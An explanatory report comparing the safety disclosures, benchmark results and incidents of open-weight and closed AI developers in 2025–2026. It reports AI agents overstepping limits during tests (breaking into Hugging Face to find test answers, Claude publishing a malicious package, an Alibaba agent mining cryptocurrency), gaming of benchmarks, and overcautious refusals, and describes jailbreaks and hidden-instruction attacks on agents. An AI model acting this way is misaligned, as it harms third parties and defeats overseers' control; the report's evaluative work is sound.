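The risk indicators favour the open-weight developers, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Two of the five open-weight developers (IBM and AI21 Labs) and two of the eight closed ones (Anthropic and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Of the other three open-weight developers, Alibaba earns no points for risks, and DeepSeek and Meta earn one each.

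The closed developers' advantage on safeguards in the model depends on one indicator, which covers how a company protects its weights against theft or unauthorised release. Eight companies earn this point. Judging by their other scores, they are six closed developers plus IBM and AI21 Labs. The indicator is a poor fit for weights that a company releases openly. On the other four indicators in the group, open-weight developers average 30% and closed developers 31%.

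The difference is larger for safeguards in products built on the model, such as protection against users who try to trick it or ways to detect text it generated. Five of the eight closed developers earn every point here, as do IBM and AI21 Labs, but DeepSeek earns none. An open-weight developer cannot force other companies to use such safeguards, but it can recommend some and describe those in its own app.

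Wan and colleagues group a few safety indicators with other matters, so they fall outside these 22. One is whether a developer discloses its risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which it would test a model further or refuse to release it. Seven companies disclose them. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral do not, and neither do xAI and Midjourney, so this indicator doesn't separate open-weight from closed developers either.

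The points also don't reflect how dangerous a model could be. IBM told the index that its Granite 3 model with eight billion weights cost about $10 million to build. A risk evaluation of such a model earns the same point as one of a far larger model that might help with serious cyberattacks. IBM's record shows that a company can publish its weights and also document its safety work thoroughly, but not how a company with a stronger open-weight model would behave.

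### What accompanies an open-weight release

The transparency index uses the same questions for open-weight and closed developers, so few of the questions concern risks that arise only when people can alter a model's weights. Casper and colleagues searched technical reports and model cards for information about these risks. From the organisations that released a foundation model in 2025, they chose the ten with the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. They examined the most popular of these models from each organisation, as of October 2025. They also included six image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes (realistic fake images or footage of people).

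For each model, the researchers recorded how much the documents said about five kinds of safeguard: nothing, one to three sentences, a paragraph, or a dedicated section or paper. The table counts the models whose documents said anything about them.

| Safeguard | Ten language models | Six image and video models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping harmful material out of the training data | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
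| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Widening access in stages before full release | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies and altered versions | 0 | 0 |

Only nine of the 80 possible entries contain anything. Among the language models, IBM's Granite 3.3 has a section on its training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Microsoft's Phi-4 have a paragraph each, while Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 have one to three sentences. The documents for DeepSeek-R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, LG's EXAONE-Deep and the small research model LLaDA-8B mention none of the five safeguards. Among the image and video models, FLUX and Alibaba's Wan2.x have a few sentences on training data and the other four have nothing.

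Even the six language models with an entry for training data may lack the most useful safeguard. Some documents describe safety measures in later stages of training, but Casper and colleagues think filtering the data for the first and longest stage may matter more. Models acquire most of their knowledge then, and it is hard to remove afterwards.

Only gpt-oss has an entry for testing after tampering. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

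Casper and colleagues say that their table is not a scorecard and that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. They suggest that entries may be empty because developers don't use the safeguards, because they use them without reporting it, or because effective methods don't exist yet. The most likely explanation depends on the safeguard.

The third explanation is plausible for tamper-resistance training and for tracing copies, because a developer that reports neither may have found no method worth using. In independent tests, the best methods for resisting tampering have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and many fail within dozens of steps. Tracing methods are also immature, since common changes to a model can erase the hidden marks that would identify copies.

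This explanation is less convincing for testing after tampering. A basic attack can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues, and software for running a range of attacks already exists. There is no standard procedure, and a thorough test would have to try many kinds of attack, but a company that can train a large model can afford to fine-tune it and test the result. The developers of the nine language models without an entry more likely skipped the test or kept the result to themselves.

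Developers can also widen access in stages without any new technology. For example, Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through an API for two weeks, which gave it time to watch for unexpected misuse, whether or not it did so.

The table leaves out safeguards that are not specific to open weights. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have each released separate models that check inputs or outputs for harmful content. People who run the main model themselves can turn these checkers off, but the checkers help businesses that want a safe product. Alibaba has therefore done more for well-meaning users than its nearly empty row suggests.

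A later, larger review reached a similar result. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices were largely made for closed models and miss risk factors specific to open ones. They propose four "proportional evaluation" approaches and check how many of them developers already follow. Of 37 open-weight model families released from 2025 to April 2026, only one meets all four criteria, and most meet none.

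The RAND review makes it less likely that Casper and colleagues happened to pick ten unusually silent developers. But the two reviews are not fully independent, because Stephen Casper is an author of both and they cover some of the same period. The RAND review also measures developers against criteria that its authors were proposing, so developers who released a model in early 2025 could not have known the criteria, although they could have thought to test an altered copy of the model.

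### Why these reviews can't measure the gap by themselves

Both reviews found that most open-weight developers fall short of what the reviewers consider adequate. Neither scored closed developers, so the reviews don't show whether closed developers do better.

Applying the same list to both groups would not solve the problem. A closed developer has less need to trace copies of a model whose weights it never releases, so readers could infer little about its care from an empty entry. Other items apply to closed developers too. Anthropic or Google could report what they leave out of their training data, and a company that sells fine-tuning as a service could test how a malicious customer might misuse it.

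It would be fairer to compare developers on whether they tested their models in the most dangerous form outsiders can obtain. For a closed model, this is usually the hosted version, including any fine-tuning the developer sells. For an open-weight model, it is a copy that a skilled person has retrained to cause harm. By this standard, an open-weight developer has to do more testing for the same level of assurance. Both groups could fail to meet it. For example, a closed developer might publish a long system card without testing its fine-tuning service.

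The Centre for Future Generations compares developers without scoring them. In their July 2025 report, Özcan and colleagues write that the centre's assessment a year earlier had found large differences, with robust procedures at some companies and no structured safety framework at others. As examples of what had happened since, they write that Meta had updated its framework, while Mistral had published only a scheme for moderating what users type in, with no further testing of what its models could do.

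Both companies were known for open-weight models at the time, so the example compares open-weight developers with each other. It supports the finding that these developers vary, but two companies are too few to show a difference from closed developers. Özcan and colleagues are more persuasive about the effects of having no common rule. One company may consider a model too dangerous to publish, and another can then publish a similar model after hardly any evaluation.

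They also point out that Meta's framework did not commit the company to publishing its assessments. Meta could therefore follow the framework fully without showing outsiders that it had assessed a model. When it released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment, outsiders could not tell whether it had skipped the assessment or done it privately.

### A fully open project with a documented review

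Apertus, a Swiss public project led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, gives outsiders more to check because it releases its training data and code as well as its weights. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. It defines full openness as covering the weights, data, code, training recipes and values, meaning a published charter on how the models should behave.

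The project tested the models by hand before release and reports on the testing in an appendix. The tests covered nine areas of harm, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive cybersecurity, sexual abuse, disinformation and bad health advice. The report has separate sections on safety benchmarks and on whether the models refuse harmless requests. People must accept a policy on permitted uses before downloading the final models, which also gives the project a way to send them updates.

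Open training data lets outsiders check some safety claims. Moonshot and Alibaba say they removed dangerous material before training, but outsiders cannot verify this. Outsiders can, however, inspect the datasets used to train Apertus. The project also publishes the tools for its automated evaluations, so others can repeat them. Among the companies on the transparency index, only IBM released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce, and none released a reproducible evaluation of its safeguards.

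Apertus shows that a developer can publish the weights and everything else and still test a model before release and document the tests. But it is limited evidence about companies. The transparency index excludes universities and nonprofits because their incentives differ from those of businesses, and a public project has no trade secrets to protect in the usual sense. Xu and colleagues also say that fully open models still trail other open-weight models in capability, so theirs need not raise the same worries as a model with trillions of weights.

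### When silence means no test

A published test result is fairly good evidence that the developer ran the test. A missing report is much harder to interpret, because the developer may have more to disclose than it has published. The transparency index provides some evidence of how often this happens. Wan and colleagues sent all 13 companies their draft scores, and the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of about 19 indicators each. The final scores were almost ten points higher than the drafts. Nearly a quarter of the average final score came from this exchange, and a review of published documents alone would have missed much of it.

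For example, an earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government certain precautions had published nothing by the end of 2024 about one of them, securing model weights against theft. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index had disclosed some measures, partly in response to the index. The two groups of companies differ, but some of the earlier silence clearly reflected a lack of reporting rather than a lack of security measures.

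Reviewers can also overlook what a company has published. For the six companies that did not write their own reports, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the same sources that their team searched. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the team found information that the agent had missed on eight. For Alibaba, each missed 16 items that the other found. Some Alibaba and DeepSeek documents exist only in Chinese, so a Chinese-speaking team member had to read them. The finished index combines both searches, but these omissions suggest that a single reading of technical reports can easily produce a few false entries of "no mention".

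Companies that wrote their own reports average about 54 points, and the other six average about 25. Alibaba and DeepSeek are in the second group, so their low scores may partly reflect a lack of interest in the index. But Anthropic did not write a report either and still came fourth, with 16 of the 22 safety points. A company that routinely publishes detailed safety documents can do well without helping the researchers.

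Some safety practices work only if outsiders know about them, so not disclosing them amounts to not having them. Examples are rewards for finding flaws, a promise not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith, and an address for reporting vulnerabilities. Much of the group on monitoring after release covers such practices. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney earn none of its seven points, while IBM earns all seven and OpenAI five. Unless the search missed something, these zeros are better evidence of missing safety practices than a failure to report a test of biological capabilities, which a company can run in private.

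Twelve of the 13 developers published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four published risk evaluations at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results may attract lawsuits. This would discourage both open-weight and closed developers from publishing risk results, especially alarming ones.

When a developer publishes no risk evaluation, the harm depends on whether the model is open-weight or closed. If DeepSeek doesn't publish one, independent researchers can download the model and run their own, including tests on altered copies. They usually can't do this with a closed model, so they depend much more on what its developer discloses. But by the time outsiders test an open-weight model, other people have copies too, and the developer can't withdraw it if the results are bad.

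## How the models behave when tested

On standard tests of whether AI models refuse harmful requests, open-weight models get both the best score and the worst. On one widely used benchmark, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 refuses slightly more often than any closed model, while Mistral's model refuses only 40% of the same requests. The gap between open-weight and closed models is clearer on tests that resemble real hacking work. A later Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking tasks one nonprofit gave it, while Claude refused so many that the nonprofit could not finish its test. A US government evaluation also found that GLM-5.2 would help with such work, but it ran the open-weight models without added filters and the closed ones with their developers' filters on. Its results are therefore better evidence of what the public can get from each model than of how carefully each developer trained it.

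### The benchmarks behind the Index's grades

For its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers results from four sets of public benchmarks:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests on subjects such as violence, fraud, discrimination and harassment. Other AI models grade the answers in four of the five.
- AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk. A model ought to refuse all of them, and its score is the share that it does refuse.
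- TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to score models on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, runs six tests. They cover attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email), hazardous questions about viruses, overconfidence, lying under pressure, and deceptive or harmful behaviour in two sets of text-based games.

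The table shows the overall scores, which the institute retrieved in May 2026. Alibaba's model counts as closed here because the company had not published its weights. The institute had no results for Meta's model on any of the four sets.

| Model | Release mode | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Closed | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
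| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Closed | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | Closed | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Max preview (Alibaba) | Closed | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | Open-weight | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open-weight | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
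| *Average, five closed* | | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 47.6 |
| *Average, three open-weight* | | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 61.3 |

The closed models do better on average on all four sets, but there are only three open-weight models, and Mistral's has the worst score in every column. Without it, the open-weight average on AIR-Bench would rise to 0.86, slightly above the closed average. The closed models would still lead on HELM Safety and the CAIS tests. Scores on TrustLLM hardly differ, with seven of the eight models between 0.57 and 0.62.

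Some of the numbers look wrong. Gemini's AIR-Bench average is 0.77, which is impossible because its scores in the benchmark's four areas range from 0.81 to 0.85. Gemini also scored zero on the discrimination test in HELM Safety, but its overall score of 0.87 excludes that test. Mistral scored 0.14 on the same test, which is worse than guessing among three possible answers. A model gets credit on this test only if its answer exactly matches the expected one, so very low scores may come from the wrong answer format rather than from prejudice. Dropping the test for every model raises DeepSeek's overall score from 0.80 to about 0.89, above Gemini's.

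A lead of one or two hundredths, such as GLM 5.1's over GPT-5.5 on AIR-Bench, is therefore too small to matter. Mistral's low AIR-Bench score is harder to dismiss because its model scored 0.42 or less in all four areas. Mistral reports a much higher refusal rate for its newer model, Large 4, but on three other tests. The company may have greatly improved its safety training between the two models, but we can't tell from different tests.

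### Where the individual tests disagree

The overall scores combine quite different kinds of behaviour, so the table below shows five of the individual tests. HarmBench and XSTest belong to HELM Safety, and the other three are CAIS tests.

| Model | HarmBench: resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | XSTest: telling harmless from harmful requests (higher is better) | Hazardous virology questions (lower is better) | Attacks on agents (lower is better) | MASK: lying under pressure (lower is better) |
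|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 84.0 | 41.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.75 | 99.5 | 68.0 | 53.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 43.9 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Max preview | 0.99 | 0.97 | 99.5 | – | 38.5 |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 0.80 | 0.46 | 98.4 | 75.8 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 0.68 | 0.90 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 32.6 |
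| Mistral Large 3 (open-weight) | 0.47 | 0.94 | 100.0 | 90.9 | 58.6 |

HarmBench measures how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it do something it normally refuses to do. It is the only one of these five tests on which every closed model scores higher than every open-weight one. The closed models score between 0.87 and 0.99, and the open-weight models between 0.47 and 0.80. The open-weight models also do badly on attacks against agents, but so does the closed Grok 4.3. On MASK, the open-weight GLM 5.1 does slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7 and far better than Gemini and Grok.

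GLM 5.1 ranks first on AIR-Bench, but it probably gets some of its points by refusing too much in general. AIR-Bench contains only requests that a model ought to refuse, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. XSTest also includes harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, and GLM 5.1 has by far the lowest XSTest score of the eight models.

The virology figures most likely show how many of the hazardous expert questions each model answered, so lower is better. The Future of Life Institute describes them as refusal rates, which would make 100 the ideal score. But it averages them, unchanged, with five other figures for which lower is better, and this calculation reproduces its published averages. If the figures were refusal rates, DeepSeek and Mistral would be the most careful models and Claude the least careful, which would be hard to reconcile with every other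 test of biology questions in this section.

On that reading, most models do badly whether or not their weights are public. Two closed models, Gemini and Qwen, answer nearly every hazardous question, as do the three open-weight models. GPT-5.5 answers 84%, and even the two best models, Claude and Grok, answer more than 40%. The test also strongly affects the overall CAIS results. Without it, GLM 5.1's average would be 45.7 (lower is better), ahead of Grok's 47.7 and Gemini's 49.3.

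### Harder tests of GLM-5.2

Benchmarks of this kind mostly consist of short requests. The most detailed public test of an open-weight model on longer tasks is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with recent Claude and GPT models and two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

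CAISI began with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which tended to make the model's answers less detailed.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the tester gives the model a version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, and the model has to build working code that exploits it. The model can send up to 300 messages per task while it writes and tests the code. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when nobody states a malicious purpose.

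GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models did. The test shows how willing the models were to help, because CAISI measured whether they answered and how much relevant detail they gave. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show how useful the answers would be.

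GLM-5.2 did better when the attack came from a third party. In these tests, the model works as an office assistant with access to emails, calendars and documents, some of which contain hidden instructions from an attacker. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that repeatedly generates new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

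CAISI notes that Z.ai did not report its own results on cyber capabilities, attacks on agents or safeguards, so users have to rely on outside tests for benchmark results in these areas.

SaferAI, the nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, judged the same model more harshly. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (work with both legitimate and harmful uses), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it. Yet SaferAI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in capability on such tasks.

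The two evaluations agree on hacking tasks with no stated malicious purpose. They differ somewhat on biology, where CAISI found GLM-5.2 more restrained than other Chinese models. The difference may come from the questions, since CAISI chose sensitive ones and SaferAI's tasks were dual-use. The Next Web relies on TechCrunch's reporting and doesn't give the number of SaferAI's tasks or the settings, so SaferAI's finding of no refusals carries less weight than CAISI's documented test. SaferAI's head, Henry Papadatos, argues that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities.

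A third evaluation, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mainly measured the models' capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but not consistently enough to stop the testing. AISI gives no refusal figures for the closed models it compared, so its report supports the finding that open-weight models help readily but doesn't show that closed models help less.

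A model's failure to refuse matters more when the model is more capable. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a Claude model almost seven months older. AISI points out that its simulated networks have no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

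CAISI also measured how much of each ExploitBench task the models could complete. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models for this test. An attacker using the public versions would face those filters and might get less out of either American model than out of GLM-5.2.

All of the open-weight models in CAISI's tests are Chinese and all of the closed ones are American, so the results can't separate the effect of open weights from the effect of country. One smaller study, Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), includes an American open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, commissioned the security company Superagent to carry out the study. Claude Opus 4.8 outperformed Nemotron and the two Chinese models,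 and its safeguards held up much better than theirs when an automated attacker adapted to each model's replies.

That result suggests that the gap is not only a Chinese one, but it is a single comparison in a vendor-funded study. Ubicloud also attributes part of the gap to the models' thinking traces, the notes a model writes to itself before it answers. A model can refuse in its final answer and still reveal harmful material in those notes. A developer that hosts its own model can hide the notes from users, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can read them.

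### Why good benchmark scores don't carry over

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request on a benchmark and still help with a dangerous task. GLM 5.1 refused 94% of the AIR-Bench prompts, yet it apparently answered 98% of the hazardous virology questions. Because GLM 5.1 shows this contrast by itself, the change from GLM 5.1 to GLM-5.2 can't be the main reason for it.

One likely reason is that the purpose of benchmark prompts is obvious. CAISI deliberately gave its 30 cyberattack requests a clearly malicious purpose, because the same technical work is often legitimate. Security staff, for instance, build attacks on known flaws to check whether a fix works. A model that has learned to recognise malicious wording will refuse openly malicious requests, but it has no such wording to react to when the same work is requested in neutral terms. Expert questions about viruses are difficult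 for the same reason, because a researcher and an attacker might ask them in much the same words.

Longer tasks may add to the problem. In a single exchange, the model receives one request and either answers or refuses. An agent with up to 300 messages splits the work into many small steps, such as reading code or running a program, and each step can look harmless. Safety training on single questions may not teach a model to recognize when the steps together lead to harm.

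Developers can also raise a model's benchmark score without making the model safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI testing and safety, describes this as a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench both date from 2024 and are public, so a developer could train its model on similar prompts, either deliberately or because copies ended up in the training data. The model would then learn to refuse those prompts, and its score would rise more than its general caution. Nobody has shown that this happened with GLM 5.1 or any other model in the tables.

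Old benchmarks also become less useful for telling good models apart, a problem called saturation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 common benchmarks. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results. On HELM Safety, three closed models score 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, which is little help in judging which of them would be safest in use.

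One paper proposes separating three kinds of evidence: what a model can do, how it holds up under attack, and what its developer discloses. It illustrates this with an audit of ten models that combines developers' documents with independent evaluations. The paper describes the audit as exploratory and its results as hypotheses for further research, and it leaves rankings to standardised independent tests. The audit is too small to measure the gap between open and closed models. Separating the evidence is still useful, because a single safety score for GLM-5.2 would hide that it resists hidden instructions fairly well but readily helps with exploit work.

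Claude's many refusals in SaferAI's test are also hard to judge, because a model that refuses a dangerous task from an attacker may refuse the same task from a defender. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, safeguards stopped leading American models from helping, and the company used GLM-5.2 instead. A test that counts only refusals would treat this as a success for the American models. A better test would also include requests from people with a good reason to ask, as XSTest does for simpler questions.

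### Testing a service and testing the weights

Researchers normally test closed models with the developer's filters running, so a refusal can come from either the training or the filters. When they download an open-weight model and run it themselves, any refusal comes from the training, unless they add their own filters.

CAISI tested the American models through cloud services, with the same filters the public encounters. It downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without filters. It did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, and it warns that results from those services might differ, especially for safeguards.

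There are four possible versions of a model to test, and CAISI's safeguard tests compared the first with the third:

| Version of the model | What refusals show | CAISI's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with the developer's filters | What an ordinary customer can get | Safeguard tests |
| Closed, without those filters | The effect of training alone | Capability tests only |
| Open-weight, on the tester's own servers | The effect of training alone, and what anyone who downloads the model can get | Safeguard and capability tests |
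| Open-weight, on the developer's service | What an ordinary customer can get | None |

CAISI's choice makes sense if the question is how easily someone could misuse each model. An attacker can download GLM-5.2 and avoid any filters on Z.ai's service, but can normally use Claude only with Anthropic's filters in place. A test of Z.ai's service would therefore make GLM-5.2 look harder to misuse than it is.

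The same choice makes less sense for judging whether open-weight developers train their models less carefully, which would require comparing the second version with the third. CAISI had access to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their filters, but used them only to measure what the models could do. If the unfiltered models also answered most of the sensitive biology questions, the gap would come largely from the filters. If they still refused, Z.ai's safety training would be weaker. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right.

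The Index's benchmark results are even less certain. The Future of Life Institute names the models and the dates it retrieved the scores, but does not say whether the testers used each open-weight model through its developer's service or from downloaded weights. The scores for GLM 5.1 or DeepSeek V4 Pro could therefore reflect filters that are absent when someone downloads the model.

Testers who run the weights themselves must also choose settings that can change the results. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version, and it repeated two of Z.ai's published capability tests to check its setup. Even so, the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Refusals may be just as sensitive to such details, and two teams that download the same weights could get somewhat different results.

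### Jailbreaks and altered weights

Closed models are also vulnerable to determined users, so keeping the weights private is not enough to make a model hard to misuse. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, The Next Web reports. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests, so a user who has one doesn't need a new trick for each. The finding covers only two closed models, and neither is among the best at resisting jailbreaks in the HarmBench results.

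Users can also remove an open-weight model's trained-in refusals, but CAISI tested every model with them intact. CAISI says its figures for open-weight models are therefore a lower bound on how easily people could misuse these models.

None of the comparisons in this section scores open and closed models after tampering. The closest is the Index's fine-tuning indicator, which records what developers allow but doesn't test the results. When the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published the weights of their leading models without tamper-resistant safeguards. Meta, xAI and Alibaba had done the same with older or less capable models, but kept their flagships closed at the time.

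Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune some of their closed models, but only on hosted platforms and only models older or smaller than their flagships. OpenAI was shutting its platform down. Outsiders could therefore alter the best models of the three open-weight developers but not those of the three leading closed ones. According to Axios, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

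## Incidents involving open and closed models

The number of known incidents is a poor guide to whether open-weight or closed developers are safer, because closed developers can see much of what people do with their models and open-weight developers mostly can't. A simple count would nearly reverse the scorecards' rankings. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the four highest scorers on the July 2026 AI Safety Index, have all admitted that their models, all closed at the time, broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Fewer documented cases involve open-weight models, though one of them, child abuse imagery made with altered image models, is among the worst in either group.

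### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a swarm of AI agents that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend, gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and took several credentials (passwords and access keys). The company found no sign that the agents had altered the models that the public downloads from its site.

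Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both adjusted to refuse fewer requests, and the models searched Hugging Face's database for the test's answers. They also used four accounts on other online services. OpenAI says its security team noticed the activity too, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact. OpenAI had also missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

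The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had broken into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

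Meta admitted a similar break-in less than a week later. According to Pardesi, Sultan and Dey's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, the statement came the same day the technology news site The Information reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's internal systems.

Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google said that Gemini had stopped each time before doing further damage, and that the company had not needed to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026).

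Irregular, a security-testing company, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google tests, and it attributes all of these break-ins to the same fault, which left the models connected to the internet. The break-ins are closer to one failure at a shared contractor than to separate failures at three companies. The companies report seven victims between them, but there may be fewer. One of the Gemini break-ins happened because a fictional target had the same name as a real company, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Anthropic describes the same coincidence in one of its own cases, so Claude and Gemini may have broken into the same business.

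### Harm through hosted services

In other cases, people used a closed model to cause harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude in September 2025 to attack about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The company banned the accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations.

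Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people, including minors, into sexualised images. Many of the pictures appeared publicly on X, so journalists and campaigners could document them without access to xAI's records.

The most serious claims against closed developers concern deaths. The Future of Life Institute notes a growing number of lawsuits over suicides, in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged or affirmed self-harm. A lawsuit doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death, but harms other than break-ins should also be counted.

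### Open-weight models and their developers

Altered versions of open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. They also cite research on open-weight language models retrained specifically for malicious tasks, and say that people have made thousands of altered text models with the aim of disabling safeguards. The number of altered models does not show how much harm people have done with them.

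The other two well-known cases involve developers rather than people who downloaded their models. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained users' chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz contacted the company.

Later that year, researchers at Alibaba reported that an agent they were training had diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency without being asked to. They found out because Alibaba's cloud security system flagged suspicious traffic.

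Most of these cases have little to do with whether the weights were public:

| Case | Where it happened | Would the opposite release mode have mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | The developer's own test | No |
| Break-ins by Claude, Gemini and Muse Spark | Tests involving a contractor | No |
| Espionage through Claude | Hosted service | Yes: Anthropic could not have seen it or banned the accounts |
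| Sexualised images from Grok | Hosted service | Partly: xAI could not have changed copies that others ran |
| Child abuse imagery | Copies on users' own machines | Yes: users could not have altered the weights |
| DeepSeek's database | The company's servers | No |
| Alibaba's mining agent | Training | No |

The break-ins during tests would have happened the same way if the developers had planned to publish the weights. Meta later published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the next version of the model that broke into another company. DeepSeek's leak was a failure of ordinary company security, and it exposed people who used the company's hosted service but not those who ran its models only on their own computers.

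The child abuse imagery depends much more directly on open weights. Grok shows that a closed model can produce sexual images of minors too, but xAI could change Grok for all its users at once. Nobody can do that with an image model that people have already downloaded and altered.

### Who can see misuse

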